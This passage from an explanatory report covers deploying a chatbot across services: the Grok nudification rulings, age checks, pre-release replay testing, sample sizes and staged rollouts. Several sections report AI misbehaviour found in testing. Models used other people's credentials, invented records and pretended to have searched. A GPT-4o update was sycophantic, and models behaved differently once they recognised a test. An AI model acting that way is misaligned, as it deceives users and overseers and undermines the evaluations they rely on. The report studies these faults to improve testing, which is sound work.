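Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok entirely by January 15, according to Matthews. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reports that on March 26, 2026, a Dutch court banned xAI from generating or distributing images that undress people without their explicit consent, and from offering Grok on X while in breach of the order. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

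In June, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that both companies had broken privacy law. It recommended that they suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show that the safeguards worked. They refused, saying that new measures made a suspension unnecessary, but agreed to annual independent audits of @Grok, the Grok tab and the separate app and website. The office considered the matter unresolved because the companies had not shown that the measures worked.

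Other cases are still open. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began investigating X on January 12. By October 14 it had not reached even a provisional decision, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The European Commission opened a case on January 26 to examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). In early December, Vergnolle still described the outcome as yet to come.

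A new EU ban has been in force since December 2. It covers AI systems whose purpose is to create such images and systems that companies put on the market "without reasonable safety measures" to prevent them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*. Because the ban applies to AI systems, a company probably could not comply by securing public replies while leaving its separate app without safeguards.

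### Telling a justified difference from one that moves the harm

X had a good reason to start with public replies, because @Grok could post an altered picture directly under the victim's post, where the victim's friends and followers would see it. Closing the most public entry point within hours is a sensible emergency measure, but the same request should not keep working elsewhere for days.

To test whether entry points should have different rules, the developer can imagine a user getting the forbidden output from the least restricted one and copying it to the most public one. If the copy would do about as much damage as the chatbot's own post, the developer should block the output everywhere. Different rules are justified if most of the damage would come from the chatbot itself speaking to that audience.

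The chatbot may tell a crude joke in a private chat to an adult who asked for one, but not in a thread of strangers. If the user then posts the joke, they do so under their own name, and they could have written it themselves. Private memories can also be allowed in private chats but kept out of public replies, since the harm lies in the chatbot disclosing something the user had not chosen to share. Looser private rules are not justified for images that undress a real person, because these harm that person wherever the user makes them. Grok's edit button even made it easy to carry the result back to X.

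The subscriber limit fails for the same reason, because paying for a picture does not make it less harmful to the person shown. Blocking by country also fails if the block depends on where the user is, because someone in a country without a relevant law can still undress a picture of a person who lives in the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026), which brought and won the Dutch case, argues that the ruling bars Grok from offering the function anywhere in the world because Grok does not check where victims live. This is the winning side's interpretation, but it follows the same logic.

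The thought experiment shows where harm could move, and the logs can show whether it did. The share of harm that moved is

displacement = rise in harmful conversations at other entry points ÷ fall at the restricted entry point

Suppose a craze raises the number of harmful conversations in the imaginary chatbot's public replies from 50 a day to 1,050. The developer restricts public replies, and the number falls to 150. Over the same days, harmful conversations in the app rise from 500 to 1,130, while they stay at 300 in the messenger and 150 in groups.

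| Entry point | Before the restriction | After the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Public replies | 1,050 | 150 |
| Developer's own app | 500 | 1,130 |
| Private messenger | 300 | 300 |
| Group chats | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,730 |

Public replies fell by 900 and the app rose by 630, so displacement is 630 ÷ 900, or 70%. Someone watching only public replies would see an 86% improvement, although the total dropped by only 13.5%. This assumes that the craze would otherwise have held steady. If it was still growing, some of the rise in the app would have happened anyway. Comparing these figures with those from a country where the developer had not yet restricted public replies would help to separate displacement from growth.

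X told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its measures had cut Grok's "unwanted sexual content violations" by about half, but did not give the starting total. xAI said it had no reliable way to count harmful deepfakes on Grok's separate app and website. Without that count, nobody can tell whether people stopped making the images or made them there instead of on X.

### Protecting children across services

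Rules for children should apply at every entry point. If the imaginary chatbot's app bars a 14-year-old from sexual role-play but the messenger connector does not know the user's age, the teenager can avoid the rule by switching to the messenger. If 5% of conversations in the private messenger involve someone under 18, the age rule has no effect in 15,000 conversations a day.

X and Grok are a documented example of two services in one corporate group that needed different methods. X has accounts and an age check, so it can show pornography to some users and hide it from others. But Ofcom found that, under specific conditions, accounts that had not passed the check could see age-restricted pornography. This fault was separate from the reports about Grok that had led to the investigation. X fixed it, and Ofcom then dropped child protection from its active investigation without ruling on whether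 X had broken the law.

The Online Safety Act, the British law that Ofcom enforces, does not fully cover chatbots, so Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the separate Grok service and negotiated instead. By October 2026, SpaceXAI had stopped people with British internet addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornography with Grok's image tools, both in the app and through links. It had also stopped its companion chatbots, such as Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with users in Britain, according to Ofcom.

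An age check lets adults keep access, but a fault in it exposes children. Blocking the whole country also shuts out adults, but it requires no information about age, so it suits a website that people can use without an account. People can probably get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes a device appear to be in another country. Ofcom continues to monitor the new restrictions but has published no measurements of how well they work.

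The imaginary chatbot should probably apply the rules for teenagers to everyone in the messenger, groups and public replies, but let adults lift them in private chats by linking an app account that has passed an age check. Adults who do not want to link an account would lose access to some content. Public replies should follow the rules for teenagers even when the user is a verified adult, because a child may be reading the thread.

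### What the service's owner controls

When a chatbot runs outside its developer's own app, the developer works under another company's rules. That company decides whether automated accounts may post, how often, how they must identify themselves and when to expel them.

Rate limits can protect users. A strict one would have stopped Tay from posting several times a second when it came back online by accident. But rate limits can also slow down repairs. If a service let the developer delete only 500 posts an hour, deleting one day of the imaginary chatbot's public replies would take 100 hours, assuming one post per conversation. The developer should ask in advance whether deletions count towards the limit and whether the owner can lift it in an emergency.

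The owner usually decides where a label can appear, but whether one is required increasingly depends on the law. Since August 2, 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell people that they are talking to an AI, and deepfakes have had to be labeled, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In the app, a notice at the start of a chat may be enough. Someone who sees a single public reply will not have seen that notice, so the account name or the reply itself needs to identify the chatbot.

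The owner's strongest power is to cut off access, and WhatsApp is the clearest recent example. Meta changed its terms for businesses that use WhatsApp, and European regulators feared the change would keep out other companies' AI assistants and leave users with only Meta's. After the European Commission began to investigate, Meta offered rivals access for a fee. On June 9, 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore access while the investigation continued (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta had five days to comply, according to Stan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*, and could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it did not.

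Meta said it would appeal. It objected that the order lets OpenAI and other very large companies use for free a product that many European businesses pay for. It also argued that the assistants put technical pressure on WhatsApp and did not need the service to reach users. The Commission rejected both arguments and the claim that paid access was good enough, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, which summarises the full decision. Meta must restore the earlier conditions, including free service messages, until the investigation ends or June 2029 at the latest. The order does not settle whether Meta broke competition law.

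A messaging service owner that runs a rival chatbot has a commercial reason to exclude others, so a developer cannot assume that good behaviour will protect its access. If the imaginary chatbot's private and group chats both ran on WhatsApp, losing access would end 450,000 of its million daily conversations. Many of those users would move to the app or to public replies. The developer should therefore keep age checks, blocked subjects and records of abuse on its own servers, and link them across services where users have agreed, so that these safeguards still apply when someone moves from WhatsApp.

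## Testing an update for each service before release

An update can break a safeguard that the developer did not change. The updated model may follow the messenger's system prompt less closely, or it may write longer answers that push a helpline number past the length limit for public replies. The developer therefore needs to test the whole release, including the connectors, at every entry point, because a good result in the app is only weak evidence about the others.

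### Replaying real conversations

Users' recent messages are the best starting material for tests. In a replay test, the developer takes a real conversation, cuts it off after one of the user's messages and has the new release write the next reply, which the user never sees.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They used only conversations from users who allowed it, and removed identifying details. They used a grading model to detect 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about tool use, then ran the same grader on live conversations to check the forecasts.

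When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour for which OpenAI also had a set of deliberately difficult prompts, replay was correct 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts, which is little better than chance. OpenAI now uses replay in its safety review before release, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

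Replay was worse at predicting how common a fault would be. Its forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the live rate. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed. The worst forecast was for a fault in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

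Williams and colleagues found that most of the large errors came from differences between the test setup and the live one, not from using conversations with an older model. If the test setup had matched the live one exactly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The imaginary chatbot's developer should therefore replay each conversation through the real connector, with that service's prompt, length limit, age information and classifiers. Only the last step should change, so that the connector posts to a private test account. Otherwise the test could end up in public, as happened with Tay's accidental return. The developer also needs to save the original thread and search results, because the transport authority may have since changed its page about night buses. It is better to use recent conversations, because the rates of misbehaviour often varied more within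 one release than between two.

### Adding the people whom replay misses

Replay cannot cover a feature that nobody has used yet. It also tests only a single reply from the new release. Even if the replayed conversation is 30 turns long, the old release wrote the chatbot's earlier replies, so replay misses any problem that the new release would have developed gradually.

To test long conversations, the developer can have a second model play the user, as Kirgis and colleagues did, and score every turn. They found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help less often as conversations went on. This is some of the more direct evidence that a safeguard can weaken during a chat, but it concerns one model and simulated users with delusions or similar beliefs. OpenAI is still adding longer interactions to its tests, according to its *How we measure alignment*.

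The simulated users should include hostile users and minors. The hostile users should rephrase refused requests and try to plant false memories in the chatbot. Adults or models can play the minors, both on accounts with a known age and on services that don't share users' ages.

The developer also needs tests in each main language, written by people who speak it, because translated English prompts miss slang and local ways of asking. The UK AI Security Institute took a similar approach with RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. It is based on how real users ask and covers five languages in text and speech.

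A learning chatbot may behave differently with a new user than with someone it has months of memories about, so some test accounts should start empty and others should hold a realistic learned state.

### Choosing among the combinations

These conditions multiply quickly. Suppose the developer wants to cover four entry points, five languages, three age situations (verified adult, known teenager and unknown), three conversation lengths, ordinary and hostile users, and empty and full memories. That makes

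4 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 720 combinations

At 3,000 conversations each, the test would need 2.16 million conversations, many of them long.

Software testers often settle for covering every pair of conditions. In this example, 20 well-chosen combinations can cover every language at every entry point, every age situation with every conversation length, and so on. Those 20 would expose a fault that always appears in long Spanish conversations, but could miss one that needs three conditions at once, such as a teenager writing in Spanish in a private chat.

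A random sample of replayed conversations covers the common combinations roughly in proportion to their use. The developer should also add by hand any combination where the harm would be severe, even if it is rare in live traffic.

### How many conversations each entry point needs

Suppose a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations. The probability that n randomly chosen conversations are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

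(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 3,000 conversations show no harm, the true rate is therefore probably below 1 in 1,000. Showing this separately for four entry points takes 12,000 clean conversations.

Testing 12,000 conversations in one pool is much less useful. If the pool has the same mix as the imaginary chatbot's traffic, it contains only 600 public replies.

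| Entry point | Conversations in the pool | Highest plausible rate if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| Private messenger | 3,600 | 0.08% |
| Group chats | 1,800 | 0.17% |
| Public replies | 600 | 0.5% |
| Whole pool | 12,000 | 0.025% |

Public replies could still be harmful in one of every 200 conversations, even though the pooled result looks excellent. If the true rate of harmful conversations were 0.3%, the 600 conversations would all be free of harmful replies about 16% of the time. With 3,000 conversations, that would happen about once in 8,000 tests.

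Requiring zero harmful conversations is often too strict, however. The imaginary chatbot's normal rate is 0.1%, so an update as safe as the current release would produce about three harmful conversations in 3,000 and fail 95% of the time. Zero is a sensible limit for grave failures that should almost never happen, but for ordinary harm the developer should compare the new release with the old one. If one conversation in the test is harmful, the developer needs about 4,700 conversations in total, instead of 3,000, to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

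The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent and resemble live use, so 300 prompts run ten times each don't count as 3,000 conversations. No practical sample is large enough for the rarest harms. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of 1 million. They suggest over-sampling risky conversations and correcting the estimate afterwards. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes LASER, the company's tool for picking out conversations worth testing.

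### What each kind of test misses

Fixed question sets take little effort to run and make releases easy to compare. They catch old faults that come back, but only those somebody thought to include. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had no release test for flattery when it reviewed the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and that results from its other tests generally looked good.

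Grading thousands of replies usually requires another model, which also makes mistakes. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, a test of 3,000 produces about 30 false alarms alongside, say, three real cases. People can read all 33 in an afternoon. Missed harm is a bigger problem because nobody reads the conversations that the grader doesn't flag. If it misses one harmful conversation in five, 3,000 conversations without a flag support an upper limit of 0.125% on the rate of harmful conversations, rather than 0.1%. The developer can estimate the miss rate by including conversations that people have already judged harmful.

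Experts who simply talk to the chatbot can notice a change in tone that no score measures. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks". But a handful of experts cannot estimate how common a problem is, and they may not use the chatbot the way a lonely 15-year-old would.

In attack testing, also called red teaming, testers look for the worst behaviour that a determined person can produce. OpenAI also uses AI agents for this, which change the task after each failed attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible but doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter it.

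The most sensitive test for ordinary harm is a paired comparison, in which the old and new releases answer the same input. Most pairs come out equal, so only the pairs that differ help to compare the releases. Suppose that, in 3,000 pairs of public replies, only the new release's reply is harmful in 30 pairs and only the old release's in 12. If the two releases were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. A single pair proves little because replies to the same input vary. Paired comparison cannot reveal a fault that both releases share.

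### When the model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own conversations into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of live ones. Exam-style questions and requests for a particular file often revealed that a conversation was a test. On three measures of test awareness, the results for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for live ones.

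Newer models often consider on their own whether they are being tested. In one AISI test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which reported on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). That figure does not measure how often the model behaved differently as a result.

Anthropic's audit of the model provides some evidence that awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. In 43% of transcripts, signals inside the model linked this awareness to a concrete choice. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

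In a recent OpenAI study, models that reasoned a lot about how they were being checked respected warnings more often in live use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in live use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models even though the rates they measured differed from those in live use.

The developer can count how often the model mentions being tested, in its replies or written reasoning, and compare the rate in tests with the rate in live conversations. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check where the rates matched except in tests of attempts to get around the safety rules. These counts can be far too low, because a model may recognize a test without saying so. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.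 If the tests for one service look much more artificial than its live traffic, the developer should make them more realistic before relying on a pass.

### An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. It is a set of prompts, classifiers and settings that ChatGPT switches on for teenagers' accounts, not a separate model. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, the American non-profit Common Sense Media describes testing ChatGPT before and after the announcement. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts from July 13 to August 17 and from August 25 to September 28.

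Three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers then ran the same prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

| Replies to the 201 crisis prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
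| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

With 201 prompts in each window, chance could easily produce the three-point fall in replies offering any kind of resource. The overall ten-point fall in hotline mentions is harder to attribute to chance. Hotline mentions also changed in opposite directions on different subjects, falling from 63% to 3% for depression but rising from 4% to 58% for substance use. On suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies gave some resource in both windows, short of the group's 95% threshold. Refusals of explicit sexual role-play did not decline.

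In a separate test of alerts to parents, testers created more than a dozen new linked accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. Older test accounts with weeks of such conversations produced four alerts in total. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seemed to depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message. Testers also ran about 1,000 prompts on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, including some prompts that said the user was 13, and ChatGPT never switched those accounts to the teen version.

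Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that most of the testing might have taken place before parental controls were fully active. OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The group checked, found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, and stood by its findings. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that OpenAI also said a technical issue might have delayed alerts. The article notes that the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that ran the test.

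The linking delay may explain many of the missing alerts, but not the fall in hotline mentions. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two windows, which could have caused that fall. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by running both releases on the same day and recording which safeguards are active on each test account. The test did not cover group chats or voice.

### Writing the release criteria

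The developer should write down what will block a release before seeing any scores, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse a bad one. For the imaginary chatbot, the criteria might look like this:

| Failure in testing | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Sexual content about a child, an undressed image of a real person, or instructions for suicide, even once | Every entry point |
| A false or harmful lesson in the shared memory | Every entry point |
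| A clear rise in ordinary harm at two or more entry points | Every entry point |
| A clear rise in ordinary harm at one entry point | That entry point |
| A private memory in a public reply or group chat | The entry point with the faulty connector |
| A crisis reply that loses its helpline number to a length limit | The entry point with that limit |

If an update fails at one entry point, testers should run the failing inputs through the other connectors several times before blocking only that one. A fault that seems confined to public replies may also exist in the messenger, where the random sample missed it by chance. If it appears in both, the cause is probably shared and the whole release should wait. Releasing to only some services also means supporting two versions at once, so the developer may prefer to delay the whole release until a small fix is ready.

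The hardest release to judge is one that scores well but makes experts uneasy. OpenAI approved the April 2025 update despite some testers' doubts, and afterwards promised to let such doubts block a launch even when the measurements look good. More recently, it has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

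Experts can be wrong, and any new style may feel odd at first. A reasonable rule is that one expert's written concern pauses the release for a few days. Meanwhile, the team turns the concern into a paired comparison and asks other experts to judge the replies without knowing which version produced them. If they also see the problem, the release stays paused until the developer fixes it.

If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer should usually wait for more evidence, because delaying a personality change by a week does users little harm. The developer may have to release an urgent security fix separately, without waiting. Anyone who overrules an expert should record the reason with the release number, so the people watching live conversations know what to look for.

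## Releasing an update to a small share of users first

An update can pass every test and still cause harm in live use. OpenAI's replay forecasts, for example, predicted that one fault would occur about a twentieth as often as it did in live use. The developer therefore gives the update to a few people first, compares them with people still using the old release, and adds more people only if the comparison looks acceptable. Engineers call this a staged or canary release.

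### From staff to everyone

Microsoft releases new versions of its Office software to four groups in turn, according to *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019). A new version goes first to staff volunteers, at most a few hundred, and then to ordinary staff users, for up to a week each. It then goes to outsiders who have asked for early versions, for two to four weeks, and finally to the general public. Within each group, a random share of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. The staff groups are so small that they reveal only large faults, such as a 10% rise in crashes. Among the public, Microsoft can detect changes of about 0.5%.

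Feedback from volunteers can be misleading. When Microsoft tried a new default view for Word on Android, most of the early users who commented liked it. But engagement rose only among people who edited documents, about 30% of the total, and fell among those who just read them. The team then redesigned the feature. Volunteers for a chatbot would probably include few lonely teenagers and few people who come across it in a thread, so the developer should choose the first outside users at random.

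At Uber, software can widen a release automatically. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) gives an example in which a feature reaches 1% of users on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100%. Until the last stage, a control group of the same size keeps the old version. After each check, the system can widen the release, wait, or switch the feature off for everyone.

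The imaginary chatbot could follow a similar schedule, with an equal control group in the 1%, 10% and 50% stages:

| Stage | Who gets the new release | Minimum length | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Employees, at every entry point, in private test threads | 3 days | A missing safeguard, or one grave failure such as sexual content about a child |
| 1% | A random 1% at each entry point | 2 days | One grave failure, or about ten times the normal rate of harm |
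| 10% | A random 10% at each entry point | 16 days for public replies, less elsewhere | The above, or a clear rise in harm at any entry point |
| 50% | A random half at each entry point | 7 days | The above, or overloaded servers |
| Everyone | All but 1%, who keep the old release | 3 months | The above, or a slow decline such as worsening loneliness |

The control group has to be the same size because conditions change from day to day. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) warns that changing the groups' shares during a test can bias the pooled result. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful on Friday and 0.2% on Saturday, whichever release people have. If the new release handles 1% of traffic on Friday and 50% on Saturday, and the old one handles the rest, the new release has a harmful rate of 0.20% over the two days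 and the old one 0.13%. The new release's rate is higher only because nearly all of its conversations took place on Saturday.

For the same reason, both groups should run at the same time, so that a hostile campaign during the test affects both. The shift in the data may also have corrupted the new version itself, a problem that *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) identifies for machine-learning systems in general. This could happen to a learning chatbot if, for example, the developer trained the new version on conversations from the campaign.

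Companies also stage releases by country and service. In May 2026, Meta began testing public replies by Meta AI on its social network Threads in Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Mexico, Argentina and Singapore, according to Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?*. In July, it released new Meta AI features in selected markets through its own app and website, with WhatsApp to follow, according to CNA's *Meta adds new task automation features to AI assistant*. Staging a release limits how many people a fault can reach. But users differ between countries, so measuring the update's effect still requires a random split within each country.

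### How long a test has to run

Suppose the update raises the rate of harmful conversations from 0.10% to 0.15%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this, which statisticians call 80% power. If the releases are equally safe, the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction. Each arm of the A/B test, meaning each of the two groups, then needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

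conversations, where p₁ is 0.0010 and p₂ is 0.0015. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The result is about 78,300 conversations per arm, with about 78 harmful ones expected on the old release and 117 on the new.

| Entry point | Conversations a day in each arm, at 10% of traffic | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | 50,000 | 1.6 |
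| Private messenger | 30,000 | 2.6 |
| Group chats | 15,000 | 5.2 |
| Public replies | 5,000 | 15.7 |

Pooling the four entry points would give each arm 100,000 conversations a day, enough to finish the test within a day if the update had made all four worse. If the update had affected only public replies, the pooled rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.1025%. Detecting that increase would take about 25 million conversations per arm, or more than eight months.

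A shorter test can still catch severe faults. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a changed prompt to 5–10% of traffic and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. With 10% of traffic for 48 hours, each arm would contain 10,000 public replies. That is enough to detect a tripling of harm, which requires about 7,800 conversations per arm, but far too few to detect a 50% rise.

Putting half of all public replies in each arm would cut the test to about three days. The test would still need the same number of conversations, so a rise from 0.10% to 0.15% would still cause about 39 extra harmful conversations. But a severe fault would do more damage in a larger arm in the hours before anyone reacts, so it makes sense to enlarge the arms only after a smaller stage has ruled out severe faults.

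All these figures assume that conversations are independent, but they are not. One user who likes provoking the chatbot may have ten harmful conversations, and one angry thread may produce dozens. Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, describe the same problem in online advertising, where observations of the same user or advertisement tend to be similar. A common correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten conversations per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the test of public replies would take about 30 days instead of 16.

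The developer can also estimate the uncertainty from the data. Uber's system divides users at random into, say, ten batches, leaves out one batch at a time, and measures how much the result changes. Zhao and colleagues found that treating observations as independent produced too many false alarms on real Uber data, while this method kept the false alarm rate below 5%.

Before comparing harm, the developer should check that the arms have the expected sizes. Suppose the split should be equal but the logs contain 10,000 users in one arm and 9,500 in the other. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand tests, so something is probably wrong, such as a connector dropping some replies from the new release. Xia and colleagues note that such a mismatch usually invalidates the comparison. They also recommend a trial run with the same version in both arms, which would be worth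 doing once for each connector.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Nie and colleagues provide an unusually full public record of live tests on a social chatbot. The team built 15 versions of the model behind Meta's characters, starting from Llama 3.1, Meta's openly available model. The first seven were tested before the public launch in July 2024. Staff and annotators did most of this testing, though versions 2 to 4 also had small live tests. The other eight went out on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web between August 2024 and spring 2025. Each had a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the existing one.

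The team judged success by two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active, so someone who used the characters on three of the seven days counts as 3/7. Engagement depth is total activity, apparently messages sent, divided by the number of users with any activity. The lift is the percentage difference between the new version's arm and the control arm.

Depth can mislead on its own. If ten people send 20 messages each and another ten send two each, depth is 11. If an update drives away the ten light users, depth rises to 20 even though half the users have left, a loss that would show up in breadth.

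The table also shows how often a reward model trained on user traffic preferred the new version's replies to those of its predecessor.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model's preference for the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% |
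| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% |

According to the paper's summary, seven of the eight versions were positive on both measures. The figures in its appendix support only six, because breadth fell slightly for version 8, though this could easily be chance. Both gains were statistically significant for versions 10, 11, 13 and 14. This is still a good record for a team trying to raise engagement.

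Version 12 scored highest on the reward model but did worst on depth. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting: training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model scored highly but users did not prefer. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, had given a warning by rating version 12 better only 43.7% of the time, 27 points less than the model trained on user traffic.

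Afterwards, the team set a ceiling of 65% for the reward model's preference, with 60% as the ideal, and began to treat a wide gap between the two reward models as a warning. The paper describes the later versions as staying within these limits, but version 14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done well. The gap between the models may be the better warning sign, since it was only about 11 points for version 14, but one failed release is too little evidence to set a precise limit on either measure.

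Reward models also went out of date quickly. A model trained on annotators' judgements up to September 2024 agreed with 72.5% of that month's judgements on fixed conversations, but only 56–58% of those from the next three batches. On conversations that annotators held themselves, agreement fell from 61% to 50–51%, about chance level. A model also trained on the December judgements agreed with 74% of them and still did well on September's. The developer should therefore add fresh judgements to the reward model's training data before using the model to decide whether to test an update live.

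The published results pool the services, and neither the main text nor the appendix shows whether a version did better on Instagram than on WhatsApp. The appendix does include some results by language, which show how much a pooled figure can leave out. Version 13 had the largest gain in depth, but its replies matched the user's language in only 58% of the Spanish tests. That rose to 98% by version 15.

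### Engagement, safety and welfare

The live tests measured engagement but not harm. Nie and colleagues say that a new version went live only after passing automated safety checks and a review by attack testers, and that classifiers blocked unsafe messages and replies during use. But they publish no rates of harmful conversations for any version, so it is impossible to tell whether the characters became safer or more dangerous as people used them more. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o also did well in a live test, but the company later withdrew it.

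Greater use does not mean people are better off, either. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with 2,028 British adults. Participants talked for five to ten minutes every weekday to Llama 3.1 70B, the model Meta built its characters on. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make some versions seek a relationship with the user and others avoid one.

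In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. People who used these versions still reported more sadness when conversations ended and were more eager to seek AI companionship in future. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The relationship-seeking versions had no measurable benefit for emotional or social health.

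A seven-day test would therefore measure a friendlier personality when it is most appealing. Usage could then stay high after the appeal faded because users were growing more attached. Kirk and colleagues scheduled the conversations and did not measure how often people chose to return, so their trial doesn't show that Meta's gains came from attachment. But the trial gives the developer a reason to keep 1% of users on the old release for months and to survey both groups about loneliness and wellbeing.

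### People, groups and threads that mix releases

Someone who uses the imaginary chatbot in both the app and the private messenger may have two accounts that the developer cannot link. If the developer gives the new release to a random 10% of accounts, a person who has it in the app has a 90% chance of still having the old release in the messenger.

Running different releases on one person's accounts matters little for harm that the developer counts by conversation, because each conversation runs on one release. It does matter for effects that follow the person, such as loneliness or a habit of returning. Suppose each person has two accounts, and each account moved to the new release makes them like the chatbot more, adding one conversation a week on both accounts. Moving both would add two conversations a week to each account. But an A/B test that assigns releases by account would find a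 difference of only one, because some people in the control arm also have the new release on their other account.

*People and Cookies* (Coey and Bailey, 2016) measured this problem in Facebook's advertising data. Cookies are small files that identify a browser, and one person often has several. Tests that assigned cookies at random underestimated the effect of advertisements on people by a factor of about three, and needed two to three times as many people as tests that assigned each person to a single group. In the simplest case, the factor equals the number of cookies per person. *The Identity Fragmentation Bias* (2020) reaches the same result for tests that use equal assignment probabilities on every site and device, but finds that without further assumptions a test can either underestimate or overestimate the effect.

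It is better to give all of a person's linked accounts the same release than to drop people who appear in both arms. *What Cookie-Based Advertising Effectiveness Fails to Measure* found that such people were more engaged and spent more than others, so removing them would leave an unrepresentative group of lighter users. For unlinked accounts, the developer can still trust rates of harm at each entry point but should be wary of results about loyalty or wellbeing.

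If the developer randomly assigns each member of a six-person group chat to one of two releases with equal probability, the chance that all six get the same release is only about 3%. When a group is split, everyone reads replies from both releases, and each release continues a conversation that the other has shaped. Assigning the whole group to one release solves most of this. Similarly, everyone who tags the chatbot under the same public post should get the same release.

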